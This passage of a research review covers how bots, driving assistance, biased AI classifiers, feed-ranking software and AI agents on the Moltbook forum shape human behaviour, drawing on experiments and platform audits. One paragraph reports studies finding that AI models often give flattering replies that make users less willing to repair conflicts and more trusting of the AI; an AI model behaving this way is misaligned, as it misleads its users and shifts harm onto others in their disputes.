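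Adding bots that always cooperate has had less consistent results. According to the review by Tsvetkova and colleagues, a few hidden bots of this kind can raise cooperation if they are spread widely through the network. In another experiment, hidden and well-spread bots made no difference. Groups with identifiable bots have done no better than groups of people alone. One reason the review gives is that people wait for others to cooperate first, but become more likely to exploit them once they see many cooperators. A bot that helps people leave a bad partner gives them less opportunity to exploit others. Training bots on human behaviour doesn't reliably help either. In a game about forming groups, such bots adapted slowly, and mixed groups did worse than groups of only people or only bots.

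### Driving assistance and taking turns

The bots in these games were players themselves, but in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had machines assist the human players. Over the internet, two participants drove small robot cars towards each other on a road with room for one. A driver could avoid a crash by leaving the road, which cut the car's speed by 75%. Each pair played ten rounds, and each driver earned up to $1.50 a round for arriving quickly.

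Let b be what a driver earns from a clear run and c what a driver loses by swerving. If one driver gives way, the pair earns 2b − c, and by taking turns they can share the loss fairly. If both swerve they earn 2b − 2c, and if neither does they crash and earn nothing. With *autosteering*, if neither driver gives way, both cars swerve automatically at the last moment, and each driver loses c* instead of crashing. As long as c* is no more than c, a driver earns at least as much by going straight as by giving way, whatever the other does. So neither has a reason to yield, and the pair loses 2c* a round instead of c. They would do better by taking turns if c* is more than half of c.

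The main experiment had 240 participants, with 15 pairs in each of eight conditions. Without assistance or messages, exactly one driver gave way in 34.6% of rounds and the cars crashed in 10.7%. With *autobraking*, which stops a car once when it gets close to another but leaves the steering to the driver, the share of rounds in which exactly one driver gave way rose to 48.6%. Autosteering reduced this share to 4.7%, though it also reduced crashes. The table shows the share of rounds in which drivers gave way as part of taking turns, with and without buttons for sending "Go ahead" and "Thank you".

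| Assistance | Turn-taking without messages | Turn-taking with messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Autobraking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Autosteering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

With 15 pairs playing ten rounds each, 5.3% is eight rounds, which could all come from one or two pairs, so the differences among the small figures mean little. The difference between 24.7% or 32.0% and zero is much more reliable, and it fits the prediction from the payoffs. Being able to send messages did not help drivers with autosteering, because they rarely sent any.

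In an additional experiment with 60 people, some pairs drove five rounds with autosteering and then five without. The effect on reciprocity persisted after the autosteering stopped, which suggests that the pairs had failed to develop a habit of reciprocating and were not just responding to each round's incentives. Five rounds are too few to show whether they would have developed the habit later.

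*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up in which 120 pairs drove physical or virtual robot cars, with or without autosteering. The physical setting encouraged communication and reciprocity, but when it was combined with autosteering, the negative effect of autosteering outweighed that benefit. Autosteering also improved drivers' performance, so anyone testing only performance would have recommended it.

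In the 2023 experiment, both drivers in each pair had the same equipment, but on real roads assisted cars meet unassisted ones. By the same reasoning about payoffs, a driver who knows that the oncoming car will swerve by itself has no reason to give way. People with the safer cars might then yield every time.

### A small bias that grows on its way through an AI

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied how an error in judgement passed from people to an AI and then to other people. Their experiments had 1,401 participants in total. In the first stage of the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces for half a second per set and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53.08% of the time. The rate fell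 from 56.72% in the first block of trials to an average of 51.87% in the later ones.

Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on these 5,000 judgements. When they tested it on 300 new sets, half of which were again more sad, it classified 65.33% as more sad. The error grew from about 3 percentage points to about 15.

The bias grew because the human answers were noisy, with only 63% of them correct. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the labels are random except that 53% of them are "sad". The pictures then don't help predict the labels, and the best strategy is to answer "sad" every time, which is right 53% of the time. Answering "sad" at random 53% of the time would be right only 50.2% of the time. Training for accuracy therefore turns a slight tilt into a complete one, and a network that Glickman and Sharot trained on such labels classified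 every set as sad. When they trained it on correct labels and switched just enough of them to create the same 3-point tilt, its error stayed at 3 points. With fully correct labels, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias. So the AI did not inevitably amplify the bias, but noisy labels are common where people make quick or subjective judgements, and a small shared error is also hard to notice there.

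A new group of 50 people then worked with the biased network. Beforehand, they had judged 49.9% of the sets to be more sad, so they had no overall bias. In each of the next 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. They switched in 32.72% of the cases where the network disagreed. Their first answers also shifted towards the network's bias, from 50.72% "more sad" in the first block with the network to 61.44% in the last, with an average of 56.3%. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so they were not simply copying it.

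For comparison, Glickman and Sharot ran the chain with people in place of the network. The people in the middle saw 100 sets with the first group's answers and then judged ten sets themselves. They chose "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly different from the first group's rate. When another 50 people saw these answers, their own judgements did not change significantly. Two further groups received false information about whose answers they were seeing. The table gives the results, including the average change from baseline in each group's own first answers.

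| Source of the answers | What participants heard | Switched when it disagreed | Change in "more sad" answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | +6.4 |
| AI | Human | 16.8% | +3.9 |
| Human | AI | 31.8% | +2.5 |
| Human | Human | 11.3% | +0.9 |

Whether people switched their answers depended mostly on how the other answers were labelled. They deferred about a third of the time to answers labelled as coming from an AI, even when those answers came from other people. The lasting drift in their own judgement depended on both the label and the answers, and it was largest when a biased AI was presented as an AI.

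The comparison is a little unfair to human influence, because the network was one consistent source, while the supposed human partner's answers came from 50 different people, six from each. A single person with a steady 15-point bias might well have passed on more of it. The experiment does show that the network developed a steady bias of that size from a 3-point bias, while an ordinary group of people did not. The network and the people also learned from different amounts of data, but Glickman and Sharot report that the network still amplified the bias more when both learned from identical data.

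The term "feedback loop" goes somewhat beyond what Glickman and Sharot tested. They ran only one circuit, because they did not train a second network on the last group's answers. A bias of 3.1 points in the first group led to an average bias of 6.3 points in the last one, or 11.4 in the final block, which is a gain of about 2 to 3.7 in the gain formula. At that gain, repeated circuits would keep enlarging the error until it reached its ceiling, but only if people also carried the bias into later work that became training data. Glickman and Sharot say they do not know how long the bias lasts.

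Another experiment tested whether people also learn from an accurate machine. Participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, with help from three programs in turn. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points, and one was wrong by just as much on average but in no consistent direction. Among 120 people, the biased program increased the overestimate in their own answers from 0.62 points to 2.66. The accurate one reduced their average error from 15.03 points to 13.48. In follow-ups with 50 people each, who used a single program for longer, the bias reached 5.03 points and the improvement in accuracy was 3.55. People thus learned from the accurate program, and they picked up only a fraction of the biased program's error. They believed the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal.

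The last main experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results were White men. Participants chose which of six people who differed in race and sex was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing some of these pictures for 1.5 seconds per trial. They chose White men 32.36% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.20% afterwards. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead, the rate went from 28.42% to 27.28%. Part of the change may have come from participants guessing what the experimenters wanted, since they had just seen pictures labelled as financial managers before picking one. Glickman and Sharot repeated the result in a slightly different version of the task, but that was not an independent replication.

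### Small stakes and simple machines

The music, colouring and driving experiments avoided interference because the experimenters assigned people to separate groups and treated how members influenced one another as part of the result. But each group counts as only one observation. The 14,341 music listeners formed only 16 groups that could see download counts, and the 4,000 people in the colouring game formed 20 groups for each type of bot.

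The games were also short, with little to gain or lose. Shirado and Christakis paid participants in the colouring game $2, plus a bonus of up to $3, for a session of at most half an hour. At least half of the visitors to the music site downloaded nothing. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where there are advertisements, critics and friends. But players who collided in the driving game lost only a small bonus, and people who fear injury would presumably give way more readily, with or without assistance.

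Most of the machines were much simpler than the AI systems people now use. A colouring bot follows a one-sentence rule, and the face-judging network can only judge faces. A current language model can hold a conversation, adjust to the person and advise on almost anything. The dots experiment suggests that users' own judgement could improve if the model is more accurate than they are. However, people also like agreement. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattering replies were common across leading AI models. These replies made people less willing to take responsibility and to repair conflicts with others, and increased their trust in the AI.

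As with autosteering, the user is satisfied and someone else bears part of the harm. But willingness to make peace is measured in individuals, and a quarrel involves at least two people. If both consult a flattering model, each may become more convinced of being right. An experiment to test this would have to recruit both people together.

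## Audits and activity records of online platforms

On a social platform, ranking software chooses what each person sees, as an experimenter would in a laboratory, and outside researchers have to work out its effects afterwards. In an *audit*, they collect the posts that a platform shows its users and compare them with a different selection of posts. They also study activity records, which show what people and programs have posted, liked, shared and edited.

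### Engagement ranking

According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, Twitter's users write about 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred. The platform's software removes clearly illegal posts, then gathers candidate posts for each user and ranks those posts.

Under *engagement ranking*, a post's position depends on how likely the user is to react to it. For each post, the software predicts the chance of each kind of reaction, such as a like or a comment. It multiplies each chance by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals.

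Facebook's weights became public through leaked internal documents. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports the points the company gave each reaction under its 2018 system, "meaningful social interactions". A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. The table applies these weights to a friend's photo of a new puppy and a friend's angry post about a politician. The percentages are illustrative.

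| Reaction | Weight | Chance, photo | Points, photo | Chance, political post | Points, political post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 0.30 | 4% | 0.04 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4% | 0.20 | 6% | 0.30 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 1% | 0.05 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 4% | 1.20 |
| Total | | | 0.85 | | 1.59 |

The political post ranks first because of its comments, although 100 such users would give the photo 36 reactions and the political post only 15. With the other weights unchanged, the political post ranks first whenever a comment is worth more than about 5.3 likes. The points don't depend on what a comment contains, so an insult can count as much as congratulations.

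Facebook's actual formula also multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. It gave a post credit for "downstream" interactions, the comments and shares that the software predicted as the post passed along a chain of reshares. One person's feed therefore depended on how strangers further down the chain were likely to behave. The formula ranked a post higher if it seemed likely to be reshared, and the higher rank helped it spread.

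### Facebook's 2018 change

Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, announced the change as a way to give people more chances to interact with those they care about. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site. The company also had a commercial motive, because comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, dates the plan for the new metric to December 2017.

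Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests by the company's staff in August 2018, after the change, time on the platform fell, as predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Posts from close contacts were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. But in surveys that summer, many users felt that their feeds had got worse. Company researchers concluded that the heavy weight on reshares made angry voices louder, and that publishers and political parties were changing their posts to suit the formula. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

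This adaptation makes the harm emergent. The formula only sorts the posts that people write, but those who depend on the feed learn which posts do well and write more like them. This changes the supply of posts for everyone, including users who never react to an attack.

The documents are good evidence that parties believed they were adapting, but weaker evidence of how much they changed. The parties were estimating their own conduct and had a reason to blame Facebook for it. The chief executive of BuzzFeed, whose complaint company researchers cited, ran a business that relied on viral posts. Figures from outside the company are hard to interpret because of their timing. A risk-protection firm found a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics and society over the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, but the clashes could have raised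 the number without any change in ranking. Nieman Lab (2021) relays a 2019 report that the "angry" reaction dominated many pages after the ranking change, but a 2017 report had already found that highly political publishers were especially good at provoking anger.

The more direct evidence comes from early tests of a remedy, in which reducing the downstream component for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it to other subjects, Zuckerberg said he would not launch it if it materially reduced "meaningful social interactions".

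Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. This is true, but the researchers had claimed only that the change made Facebook an angrier place. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that a team was working to limit this.

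The 2018 weights are out of date. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reports that emoji reactions had counted five times as much as likes since 2017. Facebook cut this to one and a half times in 2020, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. In the example above, the political post would still lead by 1.38 to 0.71 after that cut alone, because most of its score comes from comments. By August 2021, Facebook was also expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

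### Audits of Twitter

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter's feed conducted from outside the company in February 2023. At the time, Twitter's ranking software predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a post and lingering on it for at least two minutes. The 806 participants, all in the United States, installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten posts in their ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from the accounts each participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all these posts, shown in random order.

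In an earlier version of the paper, 62% of the political posts in the ranked feed expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Ranking therefore made hostile posts about a fifth more common, but they were common without it. Judgments of the posts by GPT-4, a language model, showed the same pattern as the participants' judgments. Participants also reported feeling somewhat worse about the other side after reading the ranked posts.

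Participants only slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, and they wanted the ranked political posts less than the chronological ones. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the roughly 20 posts by whether each participant said they wanted to see posts like them. This made the feed less angry and less hostile, mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other political side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Posts from the other side had made up 16% of political posts under engagement ranking, compared with 11% in the chronological feed. Ranking by people's stated wishes might therefore spare them attacks on their own side without reducing attacks on the other side.

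When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological one, which gave its researchers a comparison that outsiders could not arrange. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2022) compared how far politicians' posts reached in the two groups between April and August 2020. In six of seven countries, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Canada, for example, it increased the reach of the Conservatives by 167% and that of the Liberals by 43%. But when the researchers calculated amplification separately for each politician, they found no significant association with party. The two calculations can differ because a party's total reach can depend heavily on its most widely seen members. The comparison did not show why ranking favoured the right.

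Huszár and colleagues studied Twitter's feed before Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and renamed it X the following July. Milli and colleagues collected their data between the purchase and the renaming. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King’s Court* (2025), which describes this as a time of significant change within the company, reanalyses those data to examine which other differences between political accounts could explain an apparent political bias.

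For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 active X users in the United States and examined their feeds from September and October 2024. They had a language model label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition, security or caring, and compared these with each user's own values. The accounts people followed tended to express values like their own, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that ranking amplified correlated negatively with users' own (−0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans). In a repeat of the study, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

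Epstein and colleagues suggest that people arguing in replies could explain this. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies matched less well, and Democrats' replies ran slightly against their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions, but code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a like. At the maximum weight, seven replies would count about twice as much as 93 likes. This might create a feedback loop in which users who argue with posts receive more posts to argue with. The data on reactions came from only 149 people, though, and Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test. The weights may also have changed between 2023 and the audit.

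### Choosing a baseline

These audits measured amplification against different baselines. Milli and colleagues used a user's most recent posts, Huszár and colleagues used the feeds of other users, and Epstein and colleagues used the pool of posts from followed accounts.

The choice of baseline can reverse a finding. Suppose the accounts a woman follows have written 200 posts since her last visit, 20 of them hostile. Political accounts are busiest in the evening, when she logs on, so three of the ten latest posts are hostile. The ranked feed shows her ten posts, two of them hostile. Compared with the ten latest posts, ranking has cut the hostile share from 30% to 20%. Compared with all 200 posts, it has doubled the share from 10% to 20%. The first comparison shows what would change if she switched to a chronological feed, and the second shows how the software selects from the available posts.

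A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, so it is not a neutral baseline. The ranking software also influences it. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts they have seen in the ranked feed, and that authors may learn to write what ranking favours. Suppose that 20% of political posts were hostile before a platform introduced ranking, that authors then adapted until the share was 38%, and that the ranked feed now shows 46%. An audit would attribute eight percentage points to ranking, although the total effect was 26. The 20% is invented, and an audit conducted today could not recover the real figure. Studying the random 1% of users at Twitter doesn't solve this problem either, because they read posts by authors whose audiences mostly used the ranked feed, which is a form of interference.

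### Likes, outrage and false news

Activity records can help show whether users adapt their posts to the feedback they receive. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) analysed 12.7 million posts by 7,331 Twitter users. Users who had received more likes and shares for expressing outrage tended to express more of it later. A scandal that angered users and their audiences for several days could produce the same pattern, so Brady and colleagues also ran experiments on a simulated platform, where rewarding outrage with likes led participants to express more of it.

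Likes can thus teach people to express outrage, and the records are consistent with this happening on Twitter. It is less clear how much of the outrage on Twitter came from this learning, or how much ranking contributed by affecting who saw each post. The records predate Twitter's sale, so although people probably still respond to likes, the size of the effect may be different on X.

Long-term records are even harder to interpret. Stafford's *The better algorithms of our nature* discusses a dramatic rise in anger in tweets about climate policy after 2016. Twitter finished moving to a ranked feed in March of that year, and Donald Trump later won the US presidency. Both events affected nearly all American Twitter users at about the same time, so the records contain no obvious group that experienced only one of them. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* has a similar limitation.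 It finds that posts about the other political side get more engagement on both Facebook and Twitter, but describes the results as correlational and the role of the companies' algorithms as unclear.

The best-known study of false news, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), also used only activity records. It traced about 126,000 stories that some 3 million people spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. Fact-checking organisations had judged each story true or false. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted, and true ones took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people.

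Vosoughi and colleagues then used software to detect bots and removed their activity from the data. The gap between true and false stories remained, because bots had sped up both about equally. People therefore account for the difference, but bots may still have spread a good deal of false news. If bots doubled the spread of every story, for example, removing them would halve the spread of false news but leave its relative advantage over true news unchanged.

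Most of the data come from before Twitter had a ranked feed, so the study is poor evidence about engagement ranking. It also predates bots that use language models to write fluent replies, so its finding about bots describes simpler programs. The preference for false stories may well persist, since Vosoughi and colleagues link it to the novelty of those stories.

### Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia records every edit, yet researchers still disagreed about what its bots were doing. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) counted how often bots undid each other's edits between 2001 and 2010. On the English edition, each bot undid other bots' edits an average of 105 times over the ten years, compared with an average of three for people. Some of these exchanges went on for years, and the researchers interpreted them as conflicts between programs that nobody had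 designed to fight.

*Operationalizing conflict and cooperation between automated software agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) examined what the edits did and found that most were routine maintenance. Suppose a page called "Car" forwards readers to "Automobile", and an editor renames that article "Motor car". One bot updates "Car" to point to the new name. Months later another editor restores the old name, and a second bot points "Car" back to "Automobile". This undoes the first bot's edit, but both edits were correct when they were made.

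Up to 2010, many bot edits on Wikipedia concerned links between language editions. In 2013 these links moved to a central database, which ended most of that work.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, agents had posted about their own consciousness, a religion called Crustafarianism and the obsolescence of humanity. These posts would be striking examples of emergence if the agents wrote them in reaction to one another, but much less so if their owners told them what to write.

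Owners had plenty of opportunity to shape what their agents posted on Moltbook. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files specifying an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some probably give their agents more latitude than others. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites findings by security researchers and journalists that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the forum claimed, and that a flaw let people post directly as any agent.

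Li tried to use timing to distinguish autonomous agents from those influenced by their owners. Many agents run on OpenClaw, software that wakes them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more. An unattended agent should therefore post regularly, while an owner who intervenes would disturb the rhythm. Li measured regularity with the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, with the same average, give 1.44. Li treated agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure and 54.8% were human-influenced. Li also traced six viral themes and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

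However, an agent can wake and decide not to post. If it wakes on schedule and posts at random with probability p each time, its coefficient is √(1 − p). The coefficient falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than three-quarters of its wake-ups. The first anti-human post came from an agent with a coefficient of 0.881. An unattended agent that posted at about 22% of its wake-ups would have the same coefficient. Skipped posts alone cannot raise the coefficient above 1, but *Autoreflection* (2026) lists other causes of irregular timing, including mentions by other agents and a laptop shutting down. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes engagement on the forum as largely automated, although more than half of the agents that Li classified posted irregularly.

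Regular timing does not show that an agent is acting independently either, because its owner can write a detailed script and have the agent follow it on a schedule. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) conjectures that for any post an agent writes on its own, some hidden instruction could have produced the same post. One exception is a post that responds to a news event faster than a person could have written and sent instructions.

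Li found no association between an agent's timing and either the promotional style of its posts or the characteristics of its owner's account. The main check was therefore a 44-hour shutdown after a security breach, when the forum reset every agent's login. Li gives two contradictory explanations of what followed and treats both as support for the method. In one, irregular agents returned first, making up 87.7% of authors in the first six hours, because regular agents had to wait for their owners to log them in again. In the other, regular agents rose to 47.9% of active authors over several days because they needed no manual help and resumed before the owners did. The broad conclusion that owners had a large influence is plausible, but the percentages are much less certain.

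Forum-wide patterns don't establish who was responsible. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed about 185,000 active agents and found many of the statistical regularities of human forums, such as very unequal activity and attention that fades with time. *MoltNet* (2026) reports that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and that early hostile posts in a thread led to more conflict in later replies. It also found that agents rarely escalated and tended to disengage. These results resemble feedback and contagion among people, but a few operators can dominate forum-wide totals. In Li's initial data, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, almost all of them on one day. When more than one of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests a coordinated script.

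Changes in agents' instructions are more informative. *Form Without Function* finds that hard limits changed the agents' behaviour overnight, but that the agents largely ignored softer guidance. It attributes behaviour that shifted with the instructions, such as the amount of posting and spam, to those instructions, and behaviour that stayed the same, such as a flattering tone and a uniform vocabulary, to the underlying models.

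*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) places test agents on Moltbook with different personalities, models and rules. One set of rules lets an agent post and start conversations without waiting for human input, while another forbids it to keep any memory between sessions. The experimenters wrote the agents' instructions, so they do not have to infer them from the posts.

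## Randomized experiments on working platforms

Experimenters can also change what people see on the platforms they already use. If they choose at random whose feed changes, the people with the new feed should otherwise resemble those without it. If the two groups' opinions later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the feed.

Most of these experiments measure *affective polarization*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political party and towards the other. Surveys often use a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives her own party 75 degrees and the other party 25 has a gap of 50. In a blog post, Cunningham (2023) cites figures that put the average American gap at around 25 degrees in 1978 and 50 in 2020, a rise of about 0.6 degrees a year.

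### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the US presidential election, randomly chosen participants saw a chronological feed instead of the usual one ranked by engagement. They spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Their affective polarization and other political attitudes did not change significantly.

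A result like this can mean either no effect or one too small to detect. According to a passage that Cunningham quotes, the samples were large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of 0.032 standard deviations. The rise of 25 degrees since 1978 amounts to 1.08 standard deviations, so 0.032 standard deviations is about 0.7 degrees if feelings are still about as spread out as they were then. The samples were probably large enough to detect a shift of two degrees, but might have missed one of half a degree. Participants answered the relevant questions after about a month and a half on average, so the result is weak evidence about longer periods.

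Two companion experiments on Facebook had similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that cut the content 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes. The other experiment removed reshared posts from participants' feeds. According to a press summary by Scimex, this reduced content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6% and lowered participants' knowledge of the news, but did not significantly affect polarization.

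The reshare experiment tested only what happens to a person who sees fewer reshares. It did not test the explanation that Larooij and Törnberg gave for their simulated platform, where reposting and following reinforced each other. That loop was still running during the experiment, because reshares were hidden from some users while everyone else went on resharing. Those users' friends still discovered new accounts through reshares, and people still had a reason to write posts that others would pass on.

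### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

Meta changed its ranked feed during the 2020 experiment that compared it with a chronological feed. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that the 2023 paper by Guess and colleagues did not report them. So for part of the experiment, the comparison was between the chronological feed and an unusually cautious ranking system.

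Using a different set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day, 3 November. Guess and colleagues had found that content from such sources was 40.9% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If 100 of every 1,000 posts in the chronological feed came from untrustworthy sources, the ranked feed would contain about 59. Without the 24% fall, it would have contained about 78, so ranking would still have reduced untrustworthy content, but by 22% instead of 41%.

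That calculation probably overcorrects, because the first 40 days of the experiment came before the election. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. One rated news outlets, and the other counted all posts from users whom fact-checkers had faulted at least twice.

It is also unclear how much of the 24% was due to the emergency measures. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) draws on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write, which describes 12 of the 63 measures. One of them demoted posts in proportion to the software's confidence that they contained hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 60% likely to break the rules lost 60% of its distribution. Meta withdrew that measure in early December 2020 and another, against voter-fraud claims, on 30 November. It brought both back after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January.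 But the fall that Bagchi and colleagues found lasted from November until March. Other measures may have sustained it, or the supply of false election stories may have changed. Outsiders cannot tell, because Meta has not published the dates of most of the measures.

Courthouse News reports that the original researchers replied in a letter in *Science*, which had published both the study and the criticism. According to Jackson, they stood by their methods and results, and noted their earlier warning that the findings were less simple than Meta suggested. Their paper did say that a different ranking system might have given different results, but readers could not have known from this that the system had changed during the experiment. University College Dublin, where one of the critics works, notes that Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, but had no right to approve the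 paper before publication.

The dispute is mainly about what people saw, but it also affects how to interpret the finding on attitudes. If the emergency measures made the ranked feed less inflammatory, they also made it harder to detect any harm that ranking normally does to people's feelings.

### Reranking hostile posts on X

Researchers can rearrange volunteers' feeds without the company's permission. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their ranked feed on X and reordered it within about three seconds. *Science* published the work in 2025.

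A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the intervention.

In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed the experiment. The extension left everyone's feed unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. Each of these groups had its own comparison group. The added posts came from other participants' feeds and agreed with the reader's politics.

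Moving hostile posts down reduced people's exposure to them by 91% and made feelings towards the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than in the comparison group. Adding hostile posts made feelings 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals (the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first and 0.17 to 4.79 for the second. But the opposite treatments had opposite effects, which would be surprising if neither treatment changed feelings.

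Affective polarization is the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and toward the other party, and the final surveys measured only feelings toward the other party. They took place the day after the experiment, and nobody knows how long the change lasted. People shown fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale while scrolling, but the final survey found no significant difference in emotions. Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. The effect is presumably smaller on people who see hardly any politics.

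### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, studied X's feeds without altering their contents. In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked feed called "For you" and a chronological one called "Following". The researchers paid 4,965 active American users to keep to one of the two, assigned at random, for about seven weeks between July and September.

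About a quarter of the participants had already been using the chronological feed. The experiment therefore measured the effect of switching ranking on for these 1,206 people and the effect of switching it off for the 3,759 who began on the ranked feed.

Switching on X's algorithmic feed moved a combined index of political views 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of people in the switched group thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The switched group also gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and viewed Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, less favorably. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), Philine Widmer, one of the experimenters, calls the effects small by the usual conventions,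 but notes that they appeared after only seven weeks and that people use these feeds for years.

Switching ranking off did not move views back. The index changed by only 0.017 standard deviations, in a conservative direction. The group that had ranking switched off was three times as large as the other, so the experiment would very probably have detected a reversal of 0.12 standard deviations. Neither affective polarization nor people's attachment to a party changed significantly in either group.

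| | Guess and colleagues | Piccardi and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform and date | Facebook and Instagram, autumn 2020 | X, summer 2024 | X, summer 2023 |
| Sample | Large enough to detect 0.032 standard deviations | 1,256 | 4,965 |
| Length | Three months | Ten days, with changed feeds for seven | Seven weeks |
| Change to the feed | Ranking switched off | Hostile political posts moved down or added | Ranking switched on or off |
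| Feelings towards parties | No significant change | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party | No significant change |
| Other political attitudes | No significant change | – | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative after switching on; no significant change after switching off |

### Why the results differ

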